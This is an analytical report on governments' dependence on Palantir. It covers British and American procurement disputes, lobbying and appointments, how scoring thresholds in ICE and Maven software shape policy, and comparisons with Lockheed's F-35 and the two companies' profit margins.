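While some British bodies were leaving Palantir, others decided they couldn't hold a competition. The Ministry of Defence signed its £240.6 million agreement with Palantir on 30 December 2025, and the state-owned electricity grid operator awarded the company £21.2 million on 25 August 2026. Both were direct awards, and according to europeanpowell, both relied on the exemption in the Procurement Act 2023 for an "absence of competition for technical reasons".

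A public body can use this exemption when only one supplier can provide what it needs and no reasonable alternative exists. The Act has another exemption for extending a system that a public body already uses. It applies if a different supplier's product would be incompatible with the existing one and would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. This second exemption describes lock-in almost exactly, but the two bodies reportedly chose the first. They claimed that only Palantir could do the job, not that changing supplier would be too difficult.

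The two claims are hard to distinguish in practice. If the grid operator depends on Palantir as heavily as it reportedly said, other companies may once have been able to do the work but lost the chance when the operator built its processes around one product. This is Williamson's fundamental transformation, except that the law then treats the resulting lack of competitors as a fact about the market.

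The Ministry of Defence has bought from Palantir since at least 2015, and the new agreement is worth more than three times the previous one. An increase of that size could result from a supplier exploiting its position or from a ministry finding many more uses for the software. The price per user or per task would help to distinguish these explanations. Twenty-one Labour MPs signed a motion criticising the direct award. Critics also questioned the role of Peter Mandelson, whose lobbying firm had Palantir as a client and who organised a visit by the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, to the company's Washington offices. Palantir said that nobody discussed a contract during the visit, and the defence secretary said Mandelson had no influence on the award.

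The ministry justified skipping a competition by saying that it has no reasonable alternative to Palantir. If that is right, Palantir meets the exit test for at least part of Britain's military planning; if not, a competition might have found an alternative. The Financial Times has since reported that the government is looking at British alternatives for defence as well as for the NHS, which suggests that ministers don't expect the lack of competition to last.

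### The Metropolitan Police dispute

London's Metropolitan Police tested Palantir's software in a pilot that joined records the force already held, then sought a two-year contract worth £50 million. Large purchases by the force need approval from the mayor's office, and in May 2026 Mayor Sadiq Khan blocked this one because of failings in how the force had chosen the supplier. Palantir sued. The two sides settled in October, and the force will now hold an open tender in which Palantir can compete.

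Khan's decision to block the contract held, so an elected politician stopped a large purchase even though the police wanted it and the company went to court. Palantir lost a contract it had nearly secured but could still win it through an open tender. Khan had objected to the procedure, and an open tender resolves that objection whichever company wins.

The lawsuit adds a risk that the simple formula leaves out. A public body that turns Palantir away has to consider months of litigation, and a small council with few lawyers might decide not to take the risk. But the right to challenge a purchasing decision also protects the public from officials who favour their friends, and Palantir's rivals could use it against the next direct award, with a better chance if they hear about the award in time. The Bedfordshire, Cambridgeshire and Hertfordshire police forces began using Palantir under a new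 contract on 9 October 2026, four weeks before the public notice appeared.

### What separates easy exits from hard ones

The sensitivity of the work doesn't explain who managed to leave. France's intelligence service handles more dangerous secrets than a hospital's scheduling office, yet it is planning to leave. The size of the contract doesn't explain much on its own either. Coventry council's children's services department had a £500,000 contract with Palantir, which is small by the company's standards. The contract is now worth £750,000, and local politicians and unions are protesting against its renewal.

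The number of organisations that have to move together seems to matter more. The housing ministry could set a date and switch, but NHS England has to coordinate dozens of hospital trusts, each with its own copy of the platform and its own older systems underneath. An advantage is that trusts could leave one at a time, and the early ones could teach the rest.

A customer also needs people who can build a replacement, or at least judge one. New York's police wrote part of their new system themselves, and Greater Manchester could refuse because its engineers had already made something they preferred. This advantage tends to disappear over time, since an agency that buys everything from outside has less reason to employ such people. The UK Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee insisted that public bodies shouldn't see lock-in as inevitable. That is more convincing for a body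 that still has its own engineers than for one that would have to recruit them first.

Trials are much easier to end than established systems because the old way of working is still there. Five police forces in the East Midlands tried Palantir and stopped, while the forces in and around Bedfordshire went from a trial to a full contract. Critics call the company's approach "land and expand", meaning that it starts small and becomes hard to remove, but the East Midlands forces show that the expansion isn't automatic. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, will face the same choice after its three-month trial, and will be in a stronger position if it decides in advance what result would persuade it to stop.

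Most importantly, the customers who left had started work on the replacement while the old system was still running. New York's police worked on theirs for about a year before the planned switch, and France has given itself at least until 2028. The NHS began the same process with four months left and found it needed two more years. An army at war might not have even four months, and it can't accept worse targeting while it tries out another system.

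These successful departures were all from fairly small or self-contained systems. No government has yet replaced Palantir in a system as large as the Federated Data Platform, so a ministry's experience with a refugee database is a poor guide to what the NHS will face. A change of government hasn't ended Britain's use of Palantir either. In europeanpowell's table of 34 contracts, extensions and trials, 20 date from Conservative governments and 7 from Labour ones since July 2024.

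Britain's two largest contracts with Palantir, for the NHS and the Ministry of Defence, both expire in March 2029. Negotiating them together would give the government more bargaining power, because Palantir could lose both, but replacing them together would be harder, because both projects would need the same small group of engineers and suppliers. Palantir is also competing for a national police data service contract worth between £75 million and £250 million. If it wins, Britain will be adopting Palantir's technology for policing while trying to replace it in health and defence.

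## Whether Palantir makes policy or carries it out

A government that can't easily leave Palantir may still make all its own decisions about the public. The dependence matters more if the company also shapes those decisions. It could do so by changing the rules on what governments buy, by gaining influence through people and money, or by designing software that settles questions the law has left open.

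The test in each case is whether a decision would have been different without Palantir. For purchasing rules, critics need evidence that a law, order or court ruling was heading toward a different outcome until the company acted. For people and money, they need to identify a particular decision that an official would otherwise have made differently, so a long list of meetings isn't enough. For design, they need to show that Palantir chose a setting without officials' knowledge and that the setting changed how the state treated someone.

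This test can miss influence that several companies share. If ten firms lobby for the same law, the law might have passed even if any one of them had stayed out, but not if all ten had.

### The lawsuit against the Army

In 2015 the US Army was preparing to rebuild its main system for processing battlefield intelligence, the Distributed Common Ground System. It wanted a single contractor to develop a new data architecture over six years, and it planned to pay the contractor's costs plus a fee. Palantir wanted to sell the Army a finished product, Gotham, at a fixed price.

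The dispute concerned the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, particularly the section then numbered 10 U.S.C. 2377. Congress wanted agencies to buy existing commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable" rather than pay to develop new ones. Before inviting bids, an agency must research the market. It must then use the research to determine whether a commercial product would meet its needs as is, with some modification, or with reasonable changes to the agency's requirements.

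In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), the Federal Circuit judges concluded that the Army had done research but hadn't used it. In 2014 MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, advised the Army to start with a commercial platform and add to it. Army analysts favoured a similar mixture in July 2015. That same month, an Army market report concluded that the Army couldn't buy the system commercially because three features weren't for sale. The report gave no reasons for saying the features were unavailable, and the judges found evidence that Palantir's product might offer all three.

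Palantir complained to GAO, which found its argument "without merit" in May 2016. The company sued the following month. The government's lawyers replied that Palantir could have bid like anybody else. The trial judge, Horn (2016), called this "somewhat disingenuous" in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*. Bidders needed special accounting systems for cost-based contracts, which a company that sold only at fixed prices didn't have. She barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had "properly and sincerely" followed the statute, and the appeal judges upheld her decision in 2018.

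Federal News Network reported that the courts did not order the Army to buy Palantir's product. Agencies keep wide discretion over what to buy, and the Army might have won if it had explained its choice. But no appeal court had previously ruled on a supplier's attempt to enforce the preference for commercial products. In *Commercial Products and Services*, Schooner (2018) wrote that experienced purchasing officials had tended to treat the rules on market research as guidance. He wondered whether Palantir had won a Pyrrhic victory, since the Army still seemed to prefer something else.

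The victory proved valuable. While the appeal was pending, the Army had chosen Palantir and Raytheon, a large weapons maker, to compete for the next phase. In March 2019 Palantir won the contract, which was worth up to $876 million over ten years, though the first order was for only $20 million, according to Defense News (2019). Industry experts told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that the government had never before picked a Silicon Valley software company to lead a defence program of record.

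This is the clearest case of Palantir changing a government decision. Horn expected that, unless she stopped it, the Army would soon sign with another company and shut Palantir out for five years or more. But Congress wrote the rule nine years before Palantir existed, and a court enforced it. Palantir won the right to compete for the work but no say over how the Army gathered or used intelligence. The court's file also contained three formal requests for the product from elsewhere in the Defense Department, so some of the Army's potential users wanted it too.

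Palantir is unusually willing to sue. Schooner cited a RAND study that found that the largest defence contractors almost never bring such cases to the Court of Federal Claims. Palantir has since sued over the Metropolitan Police contract too. An official who knows that a supplier might sue has reason to treat it carefully, but also to write down why she chose someone else, which is good for the public.

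In August 2025 the Federal Circuit ruled, by seven votes to four, that only actual or prospective bidders for the contract itself can bring this kind of lawsuit, according to Ward & Berry's *Federal Circuit, Sitting En Banc, Reverses Landmark Panel Decision on Bid Protest*. Percipient.ai, a software company, had complained that a Pentagon mapping agency let its main contractor build a program without properly considering Percipient's existing one. A smaller company that hopes to supply one component is now much less likely to be able to repeat what Palantir did.

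### Sankar's proposals and the reforms of 2025

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, wants to go much further in changing the purchasing system. In October 2024 he published *The Defense Reformation*, a treatise with 18 theses. Three months later he attached it to his *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (Sankar, 2025).

He mainly complains that the Pentagon is a monopsony, a market's only buyer, and that its rules have driven away innovative companies. He thinks contracts that reimburse costs are wrong for 95% of purchases because they reward contractors for taking longer. He would let officials move money between projects within two months instead of two years, and he would make the big weapons makers prove themselves in commercial markets. Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change* (2024) noted that his company calls itself the first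 software prime contractor.

These changes would help a company that sells a finished product at a fixed price and earns a large part of its revenue from private firms. Other theses would do little for Palantir's sales. For example, he wants officers to run programmes for much longer than two or three years because he thinks they now leave before learning more than the basics. The mixture suggests he believes what he writes, though this isn't evidence that he is right.

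Much of what he asked for was soon government policy or before Congress. In December 2024 Senator Roger Wicker introduced the FoRGED Act, which would repeal many purchasing rules and make commercial contracts the default for defence, according to Morrison & Foerster's *Is Change Around the Corner?*. On 9 April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan for a "first preference" for commercial solutions, as Arnold & Porter (2025) explained. The order also favoured "other transaction" agreements, which avoid most of the usual purchasing rules. A week later, Trump ordered all federal agencies to buy commercial products where practicable. In their legal analysis, Baxtresser, Jefcoat and colleagues noted that this second order cited the 1994 Act, under which Palantir had sued.

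Sankar praised Wicker's bill in his testimony, but it was already public by then. Sankar's treatise had appeared only weeks before the bill, so it could have influenced the text. To show that Palantir shaped the bill, critics would need more specific evidence, such as a draft clause from Palantir or a Senate aide who remembered adding a provision at its request.

There is also good reason to think the reforms would have happened without Palantir. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) places them in a series of efforts going back more than a decade. The Aerospace Industries Association, whose members include the established weapons makers, welcomed the bill. Those companies had influence too, since Wicker planned changes to ease their concerns, according to Breaking Defense's *Senate NDAA to keep acquisition reform provisions boosting nontraditional defense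 firms*. Congress then passed parts of the plan in its annual defence act in December 2025. Palantir shared the reformers' aims and publicly supported them, but nobody has shown that the law would be different without the company.

The reforms, whoever caused them, could still make governments more dependent on suppliers. Some provisions would remove rules on contract pricing and on how officials evaluate bids. A buyer who knows less about a supplier's costs will find it harder to detect hold-up. The Stimson Center's *Acquisition Reform, at a Crossroads* cites similar reforms in the 1990s to warn that weaker oversight may reduce competition and raise prices. Sankar expects the opposite because he thinks simpler rules will bring in new competitors. Both effects are possible, and prices will depend on how many of those competitors survive after the first large contracts.

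### Appointments, meetings and lobbying

In 2025 several people with Palantir backgrounds took senior posts in the Trump administration. Gregory Barbaccia, who had worked at Palantir for about a decade, became federal chief information officer, a job that shapes technology policy across the government. Clark Minor became chief information officer at the health department, which buys Palantir's software. Jacob Helberg, previously an adviser to Karp, became an under secretary of state.

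Federal ethics rules generally bar new officials for a year from working on contracts and disputes that involve a recent employer, unless they get permission. The rules are looser about general policy. A former Palantir employee could therefore be barred from a decision about one of the company's contracts but still be free to set a data standard that suits its products. Showing that an appointment mattered would require finding a decision about a standard or purchase that a different official would probably have made differently.

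In June 2025 the Army went further, making Sankar a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve while he kept his job. It swore in three other technology executives, from Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, at the same rank. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army on technology, and each officer serves about 120 hours a year. The Army said it would keep them away from work that could benefit their employers.

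Within two months, the Army signed its $10 billion enterprise agreement with Palantir. The agreement merged 75 existing contracts, which usually takes lawyers more than a few weeks, though the timing still looks bad. An officer's advice can also help his employer even if he has no part in its contracts. If he persuades generals that software matters more than trucks, he helps every software company, including his own.

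In June 2025 the Project On Government Oversight reported that Stephen Miller, the White House aide who leads on immigration, had disclosed Palantir shares worth between $100,001 and $250,000. This is a conflict of interest, because decisions he influences could raise the shares' value. The investment almost certainly doesn't explain his policy, since he had campaigned for mass deportation for years before Palantir went public.

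Lobbying records are weak evidence of Palantir's influence. The company reports spending several million dollars a year on lobbying in Washington. Its quarterly filings must list the subjects its lobbyists raised and the parts of the government they contacted, but not what they asked for. A rising total could mean the company is getting its way, or that it is losing and trying harder.

Britain publishes less about lobbying but does record ministers' meetings. Prospect counted almost 90 recorded meetings between Palantir and ministers or senior officials over ten years. The true number is probably higher. The Guardian found that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, and his chief aide, Dominic Cummings, met Peter Thiel in August 2019, but Downing Street's published log omitted the meeting.

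Palantir has also hired people who had worked inside the British state. Graeme Lamb, a former commander of the British field army, had joined the company by 2014 and praised its technology to a parliamentary committee. In 2022 it recruited Indra Joshi, who had led work on artificial intelligence at the NHS's digital unit. Palantir and other contractors hire such people because they know which official has a problem, how a budget works and what would frighten a minister.

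The NHS is the best place to look for an effect because documents show how the relationship developed. Before the pandemic, Mosley hosted a dinner for David Prior, then chair of NHS England. Prior wrote the next day to thank him and invited ideas on how Palantir could help organise the health service's data. So when Johnson asked more than 20 technology leaders for help in March 2020, Palantir's offer came from people the NHS already knew.

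Without the dinner, the NHS might have chosen another company for its pandemic data. It would still have wanted the data joined up, because it needed to know where the beds and ventilators were. Palantir's contacts probably affected who did the work more than what the work was for. Free help also carried a risk. Gareth Rhys Williams, the government's own purchasing chief, told MPs in 2023 that accepting such offers "is usually a mistake that we repent of later".

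In September 2021 Mosley sent colleagues an email titled "Buying our way in…!", suggesting that Palantir buy companies that already supplied the NHS. He thought this could remove much of the political resistance. A spokesman later called the language "regrettable". The email shows that Palantir wanted to get around political opposition, but the company didn't need the plan, because it then won the NHS contract through a competition.

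### How a threshold becomes a policy

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes what happens to officials' discretion when computers take over their work, using student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands as examples. A police officer who stops a speeding driver can let the driver off with a warning, but a camera that reads the number plate can't. Somebody still has to decide how far over the limit a car must go before the camera issues a fine, and that person, who may be a programmer, now has more discretion than any officer on the road.

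Bovens and Zouridis distinguished this from an earlier stage, in which officials still decide each case but a screen determines what they see. Palantir's government software mostly works this way. An immigration officer or a targeting analyst makes the decision, and the software influences it by ordering a list or colouring a marker on a map.

An invented example shows how much a setting can matter. An immigration office has addresses for 10,000 people it wants to find. Its software scores each address from 0 to 100 for how likely the person is to live there. 2,000 addresses score 80 or more, and 90% of those are right. Another 3,000 score between 60 and 79, and 70% of those are right. The other 5,000 score between 40 and 59, and 50% of those are right.

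| Lowest score that leads to a visit | Homes visited | People found | Wrong homes visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| 60 | 5,000 | 3,900 | 1,100 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 6,400 | 3,600 |

If the threshold is lowered from 80 to 60, officers find another 2,100 people and go to another 900 wrong homes. If it is lowered again to 40, they go to one more wrong home for every additional person they find. The law is the same at each threshold, so whoever picks the number is deciding how many wrong homes officers may visit to find one person, which most people would call a policy question.

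A minister could fix the threshold at 60 and still lose control of the result. Suppose an address earns up to 60 points for the reliability of its source and up to 40 for how recent it is. A two-year-old address from a health record gets 40 points for its source and 10 for its age, so it scores 50 and nobody visits. If an update raises the points for a two-year-old record from 10 to 25, the same address scores 65 and officers go to the house, even though the threshold is still 60. To control the result, the minister therefore has to control the weights as well as the threshold, and any update that affects either.

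Public bodies often make such choices without realizing they are making policy. In *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (2016), the law professor Catherine Crump described how American cities acquired surveillance equipment through routine purchases, often with federal grants. Seattle's police used a port-security grant for cameras and a wireless network that could track people's phones. Much of the public argument came after the equipment was installed. In Crump's cases, the police generally knew what they wanted, so power shifted from the elected council to them.

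Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that agencies buy machine-learning software much as they buy other goods, even though its design contains choices that agencies would normally have to justify publicly. These include what the software tries to predict and which mistakes it treats as worse. Officials may not realise that the supplier has made such choices, and so may not exercise the judgement the law expects of them. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies to identify these choices, explain them publicly, and buy systems whose users can question the results.

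### Who sets ICE's address scores

ICE uses software much like the invented example. In January 2026, 404 Media published details from a user guide to ELITE, the Palantir app that agents use to find potential deportees. The app shows people on a map, opens a file on each one, and gives a confidence score for the person's current address. Officers can filter the map by criteria such as criminal history and location, or by operations that ICE's leaders defined in advance.

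Palantir's case that it carries out policy rather than making it is strongest on the question of whom to target. ICE's leaders and the White House decide whom to pursue, and the company's software, including ImmigrationOS, helps officers carry out those decisions. An officer testifying in an Oregon case compared ELITE to Google Maps. He indicated that agents would rather go somewhere with many likely targets than to a single house where the person probably didn't live. By his account, officers weigh ELITE's score themselves instead of following a fixed threshold.

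Less is known about how the score is calculated. Public evidence doesn't show whether Palantir's engineers or ICE's staff decided how much weight to give a Medicaid address compared with one from another source, or whether anyone senior approved the choice. Palantir would have set part of the rule for who gets a visit only if it chose the weights and ICE never examined them. ICE could settle much of this by publishing which office approves changes to the score and how often officers find the person they are looking for at addresses with high and low scores.

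Arrest targets may matter more than the software. In May 2025 Miller pressed immigration officials to make 3,000 arrests a day. An office under that pressure has to work down its list until it finds enough people. In the invented example, a manager who needs 3,900 people must accept scores as low as 60, even if the supplier recommends 80, so the White House would have set the effective threshold without knowing there was one.

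ICE has also changed policy through software on its own initiative. Reuters reported in 2018 that the agency had altered a tool that advised officers whether to detain or release immigrants, so that it could no longer recommend release. Officials, rather than an unelected supplier, made this major change, and they could do it without a new law or a public announcement, which is closer to what critics of executive power fear.

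### Maven and the approval of targets

Palantir's most serious government work concerns whom and what the American military attacks. Its Maven Smart System gathers satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen. Image-recognition models mark objects such as vehicles and buildings. Staff can then turn a marked object into a proposed target, match it with a weapon and send it up for approval.

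Palantir provides the platform, but several companies and government teams have contributed to the wider Maven programme, including its image-recognition models. The categories those models use partly reflect what the military asks for, because analysts need to know whether a vehicle is a tank or a lorry. The armed forces, not Palantir, set the rules of engagement and the limits on expected civilian deaths. Pentagon policy requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

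In February 2024 a US Central Command official told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said people checked the results and the software didn't choose targets by itself. Central Command had also tried a program that recommended an order of attack and the best weapons, and found that it often did worse than people.

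Human approval protects against errors only if the humans have the time and information to disagree. The same Bloomberg reporting found that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Newer models should be better, but those figures show why it matters whether an analyst looks at the image or just accepts the label.

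Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the corps, using Maven, had matched the output of the targeting cell of some 2,000 used during the invasion of Iraq. If the number of targets is the same, each person is responsible for 100 times as many. Software can do much of the work that occupied those 2,000 people, such as copying coordinates between systems, but some of their time was probably spent giving the evidence a second look and doubting it.

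Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that keeping "a human in the loop" isn't enough if the supplier determines which options the human sees. They think a state must also control:

- which outputs may inform which actions;
- how tasks move between different models and reviewers;
- when a new version arrives, and whether to go back to the old one;
- the limits on what the system will do;
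- the logs.

The sixth item on the paper's list is final approval, the one that public assurances about Maven usually cover. The paper is conceptual and promotes its authors' own design, and it contains no evidence that Palantir has misused any of these controls. The list is still a useful set of questions for a defence ministry. Control over versions is particularly important, because an update to the image models could change overnight which vehicles appear as possible targets, even if the rules of engagement stay the same.

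Reuters reported that Feinberg's March 2026 decision to make Maven a program of record secured the system's funding and moved oversight from the Pentagon's mapping agency to its central AI office. The decision didn't give Palantir any authority over targets, but Maven's categories and default settings will spread as more units build their routines around it. However, Congress can more easily question a program with its own budget line, and it can attach conditions to the money. A pilot spread across several budgets is easier to overlook, although it is also easier to cancel.

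On the public evidence, officers make the targeting policy and Palantir builds much of the system they use to apply it. There is less public evidence than for ICE because the settings are secret, so a default could influence targeting without outsiders knowing. Inspectors with access to the change log could check for this in a confidential review, without having to publish anything that helps an enemy.

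### The refusal to bid for digital ID

Palantir's response to a British digital identity scheme in the autumn of 2025 fitted awkwardly with its claim that it only carries out policy. Keir Starmer's government had announced the scheme, which would be compulsory for people who wanted to work in Britain. Palantir was an obvious candidate to help build it, but within a week Mosley told Times Radio that his company wouldn't bid.

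Mosley said he had "personal concerns" about the digital ID scheme. The company's reason, he said, was that Labour hadn't put digital ID in its manifesto, so voters had never had a chance to approve it. He argued that the decision belonged "at the ballot box, not in the company boardroom". Less than three months earlier, he had told MPs that Palantir, unlike some technology companies, didn't choose which government policies to support.

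Mosley presented the two statements as consistent, since in both he deferred to the voters. But British governments do many things that weren't in their manifestos, and Parliament can authorise them. Palantir began working for the NHS in March 2020 on a pandemic that no party had mentioned at the election three months before. An emergency that nearly everyone wants the government to deal with is different from a disputed identity scheme, but someone still has to judge whether a policy has enough public support, and a Palantir executive made that judgement about the identity scheme.

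The manifesto rule fits some of the company's other choices. Trump promised mass deportations in his 2024 campaign and won, so Palantir can work for ICE without breaking the rule. If Palantir applied the rule consistently, it would be more willing to help with a harsh policy that a candidate had campaigned on than with a mild one that a minister proposed after the election. The 22-point statement calls for compulsory national service, which also makes it hard to believe that Palantir has no political preferences.

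Any firm may decline work, and an architect who refuses to design a prison is not setting justice policy. Palantir's refusal left the government free to build the scheme itself or hire someone else. In January 2026, ministers dropped the plan to make the ID compulsory for workers, after a petition with nearly three million signatures and opposition from several parties. There is no sign that they would have kept it if Palantir had bid.

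The refusal shows that Palantir isn't neutral, though it took no option away from the state. Refusing to change software that a department already relied on would have been more serious. For example, if ministers wanted hospitals to check patients' identities through the NHS platform, another supplier couldn't simply add the feature. If Palantir disagreed with the policy and refused to add it, the policy could be delayed until the NHS found a way around the company.

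## How Palantir compares with weapons makers and large IT integrators

Governments have depended on weapons makers for decades, so comparing Palantir with them helps show whether its position is unusual. A defence ministry in a dispute with the maker of its fighter jets usually has no alternative supplier, whereas the British government could have hired another company to build its digital ID scheme after Palantir declined. Another useful comparison is with IT integrators, the companies that build and run large computer systems for government under long contracts.

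### How the Pentagon lost most of its suppliers

American defence budgets fell after the Cold War. At a dinner in 1993 William Perry, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, warned company executives that the government could no longer keep them all in business. A wave of mergers followed. According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of large aerospace and defence companies contracting directly with the Pentagon fell from 51 to 5: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing.

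Between 1990 and 2020, the number of American companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 to 3. The number making surface warships fell from 8 to 2, and only one company still made tracked combat vehicles such as tanks. The Defense Department's count may exaggerate the decline in some categories. Its list of rocket makers leaves out SpaceX, perhaps because the category covers only rockets that fly once.

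Budget cuts explain only part of this. A new fighter or submarine takes many years to develop, and the Pentagon starts few of them. A company that loses one contest may wait more than a decade for the next. It can't pay idle aircraft designers for that long, so it sells or closes the business.

The department reported that studies had not found a strong link between these mergers and higher programme prices. It worried more about shortages and about suppliers with little reason to innovate. Competition had become rare for the most important purchases. The Pentagon usually awards 50% to 60% of its contract money competitively, but for major weapons and equipment the share has historically been 15% to 40%. Palantir's direct awards from the American military are not unusual by that standard.

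Palantir's market is much cheaper to enter than the market for warships. A rival needs good engineers and a first customer, but not a shipyard. France's intelligence service was able to encourage a domestic competitor within about a decade, which no European country could do on its own for a stealth fighter. An agency can still end up with a single supplier, as ICE did.

### The F-35 and the missing repair data

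Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 stealth fighter for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied countries. The American services have more than 800 F-35s and plan to buy about 1,700 more. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) estimates that keeping the American aircraft flying until 2088 will cost $1.6 trillion.

The government owns the aircraft but lacks much of the technical data (drawings, specifications and approved repair procedures) it needs to repair them. A mechanic who finds corrosion on a panel has to know how much metal she can safely remove and what coating to apply afterward. If only the manufacturer has that information, the repair has to wait until the manufacturer helps. Program officials told GAO in 2023 that many projects to improve maintenance had never started, often because the data cost too much or negotiations with the suppliers took too long.

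The mistake dates from the start of the programme. A government can bargain for technical data while several companies are competing for the first contract, because each of them wants to win. Once it has chosen one, it has to pay whatever the winner will accept for the data. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said in 2023 that the failure to secure the F-35's data was "acquisition malpractice". Other weapons programmes have similar problems. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) found that programme staff don't always plan properly for the data rights they will need.

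Meanwhile, between the 2021 and 2025 fiscal years, the share of the time that an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67% to 44%, and the share of the time that it could fly all of them fell from 38% to 25%. Missing data is only one cause. The military also underestimated how many spare parts it would need and spent too little on repair depots, and some new aircraft arrived unable to fly missions because their software was late.

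The Pentagon's bonus payments to Lockheed show how little it can demand from the company. Between 2020 and 2023 the F-35 programme office paid Lockheed more than $114 million in bonuses meant to improve readiness and the supply of parts, but both generally stagnated or got worse. The contract set targets well below what the services said they needed. It also let the two sides adjust the results for problems outside Lockheed's control, such as maintenance the services had put off. For the bonus tied to full readiness, these adjustments moved Lockheed into a higher payment band in 19 of 39 periods. Lockheed received over $55 million for that bonus, and GAO estimated that it would have earned about $30 million without the adjustments. GAO thought the adjustments generally followed the contract, so the problem was the terms the government had agreed to. Officials explained that Lockheed has "a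 lot of leverage in negotiations".

Congress has ordered the military to take more control of F-35 maintenance in 2027, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had no detailed plan for doing so. By March 2026 the Pentagon had set up teams to manage the transfer, according to GAO. It also wants to spend $13.7 billion more by 2031 than it had planned, largely on spare parts. But the new strategy doesn't solve the problem that contractors own the data, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* noted. In October 2026 Lockheed announced a ten-year framework covering 850 more American aircraft, along with parts and maintenance support. The framework isn't yet a final contract, according to Asianet Newsable's *Lockheed Martin Raises 2026 Guidance, Unveils F-35 Production Plan With DOW* (2026), so the government can still ask for the data, though it has no rival bidder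 to use as leverage.

### Lockheed and the four tests

Lockheed meets the exit test more clearly than Palantir does anywhere. A hospital that dropped Palantir's software could return to its old scheduling system with some disruption. An air force that gave up the F-35 would wait many years for a replacement and couldn't recover what it had spent on the aircraft, hangars and pilot training.

The refusal test has a less obvious answer. Lockheed could ground much of the fleet over time by withholding parts. But the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put military orders ahead of other work, and Lockheed sells almost entirely to governments, so refusing them would destroy its business. The Act also covers services, so a president could try to use it against Palantir, but an order to write good software is harder to enforce than an order to ship parts.

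Foreign air forces have less protection. In March 2025 the F-35 programme office denied rumours that the aircraft had a remote "kill switch". But an F-35 fleet cut off from American parts and software updates would gradually become unusable, so Washington would have little need for one. Allies that bought the F-35 accepted the same risk that now worries people about Palantir in the NHS, in an area more important to their defence.

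Elected politicians can still overrule a weapons maker. In 2009 Robert Gates, the defense secretary, wanted to stop buying another Lockheed fighter, the F-22, after 187 aircraft. Lockheed had suppliers in most states, and many members of Congress wanted to protect the jobs. That made the decision harder, but the Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove money for seven more, and production ended.

Weapons makers therefore don't have state-like power, even though their customers depend heavily on them, because the companies don't make decisions about the public. Palantir's software, unlike an F-35, can sort a country's residents into those officials should visit and those they should leave alone. Lockheed could double its prices without changing how the government treats anyone at home, whereas a new setting in an immigration database could change that treatment at no extra cost, and legislators wouldn't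 notice it in a budget hearing.

Maven is closer to a weapon, and the F-35 is a useful precedent. The aircraft classifies radar signals by comparing them with a library of known threats. Government laboratories, the main one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, write those libraries using tools that Lockheed supplies. A defence ministry that wanted to control Maven's categories could similarly have its own staff write them.

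### What the profit margins show

| Third quarter of 2026 | Lockheed Martin | Palantir |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20.7bn | $2.3bn |
| Revenue from the US government | About $15bn (estimate) | $953m |
| US government's share of revenue | 73% (2024) | 41% |
| All governments' share of revenue | Nearly all | About 49.5% |
| Operating profit | $2.4bn | $1.1bn |
| Operating margin | 11.8% | 46.9% |

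The Lockheed figures come from Lockheed Martin (2026), except for the government's share, which the company last gave as 73% in its annual report for 2024. The $15 billion estimate applies that share to the later quarter. Palantir's total for all governments is its total revenue minus the $1.168 billion of commercial revenue reported in 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary of its earnings call.

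An operating margin is the share of revenue a company keeps after paying the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. Palantir keeps 47 cents of each dollar and Lockheed keeps 12, so Palantir made almost half as much operating profit as Lockheed from about a ninth of the revenue.

A high margin can be a sign of bargaining power over customers who can't leave. But successful software companies would have high margins even if every customer were free to leave, because a copy costs so little. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year developing a program and $2 million a year per customer installing and supporting it. It charges each customer $15 million a year.

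| Customers | Revenue | Costs | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $150m | $120m | $30m | 20% |
| 20 | $300m | $140m | $160m | 53% |

Palantir's operating margin rose from 15.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 33.3% a year later, according to Barchart's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Beats Expectations in Strong Q3* (2025), and Palantir reported 47% in 2026. In the last year of that period, its quarterly revenue rose by about $1.13 billion and its costs by only about $440 million, so roughly 61 cents of each extra dollar became operating profit. Webull's *Palantir (PLTR) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) gives an adjusted gross margin of 84%, so the direct cost of providing the software, before research, sales and stock-based pay, was only about a sixth of revenue. Lockheed, by contrast, has to buy more titanium for every aircraft, and its margin barely moved over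 the same period, from 12.5% to 12.3% in the figures of Lockheed Martin (2025) and then to 11.8%.

Software costs little to copy, which explains how such a margin is possible but not why it lasts. In a market with several equally good products, a rival would offer the same thing for $12 million and the price would fall. Palantir may avoid this because its product is better than anything else on sale, because its customers can't switch, or for both reasons. The company-wide margin isn't enough to tell which, especially as half the revenue now comes from private companies. Comparing what a new customer and a ten-year customer pay for the same service would reveal more. If the older customer pays more, lock-in is the likely reason.

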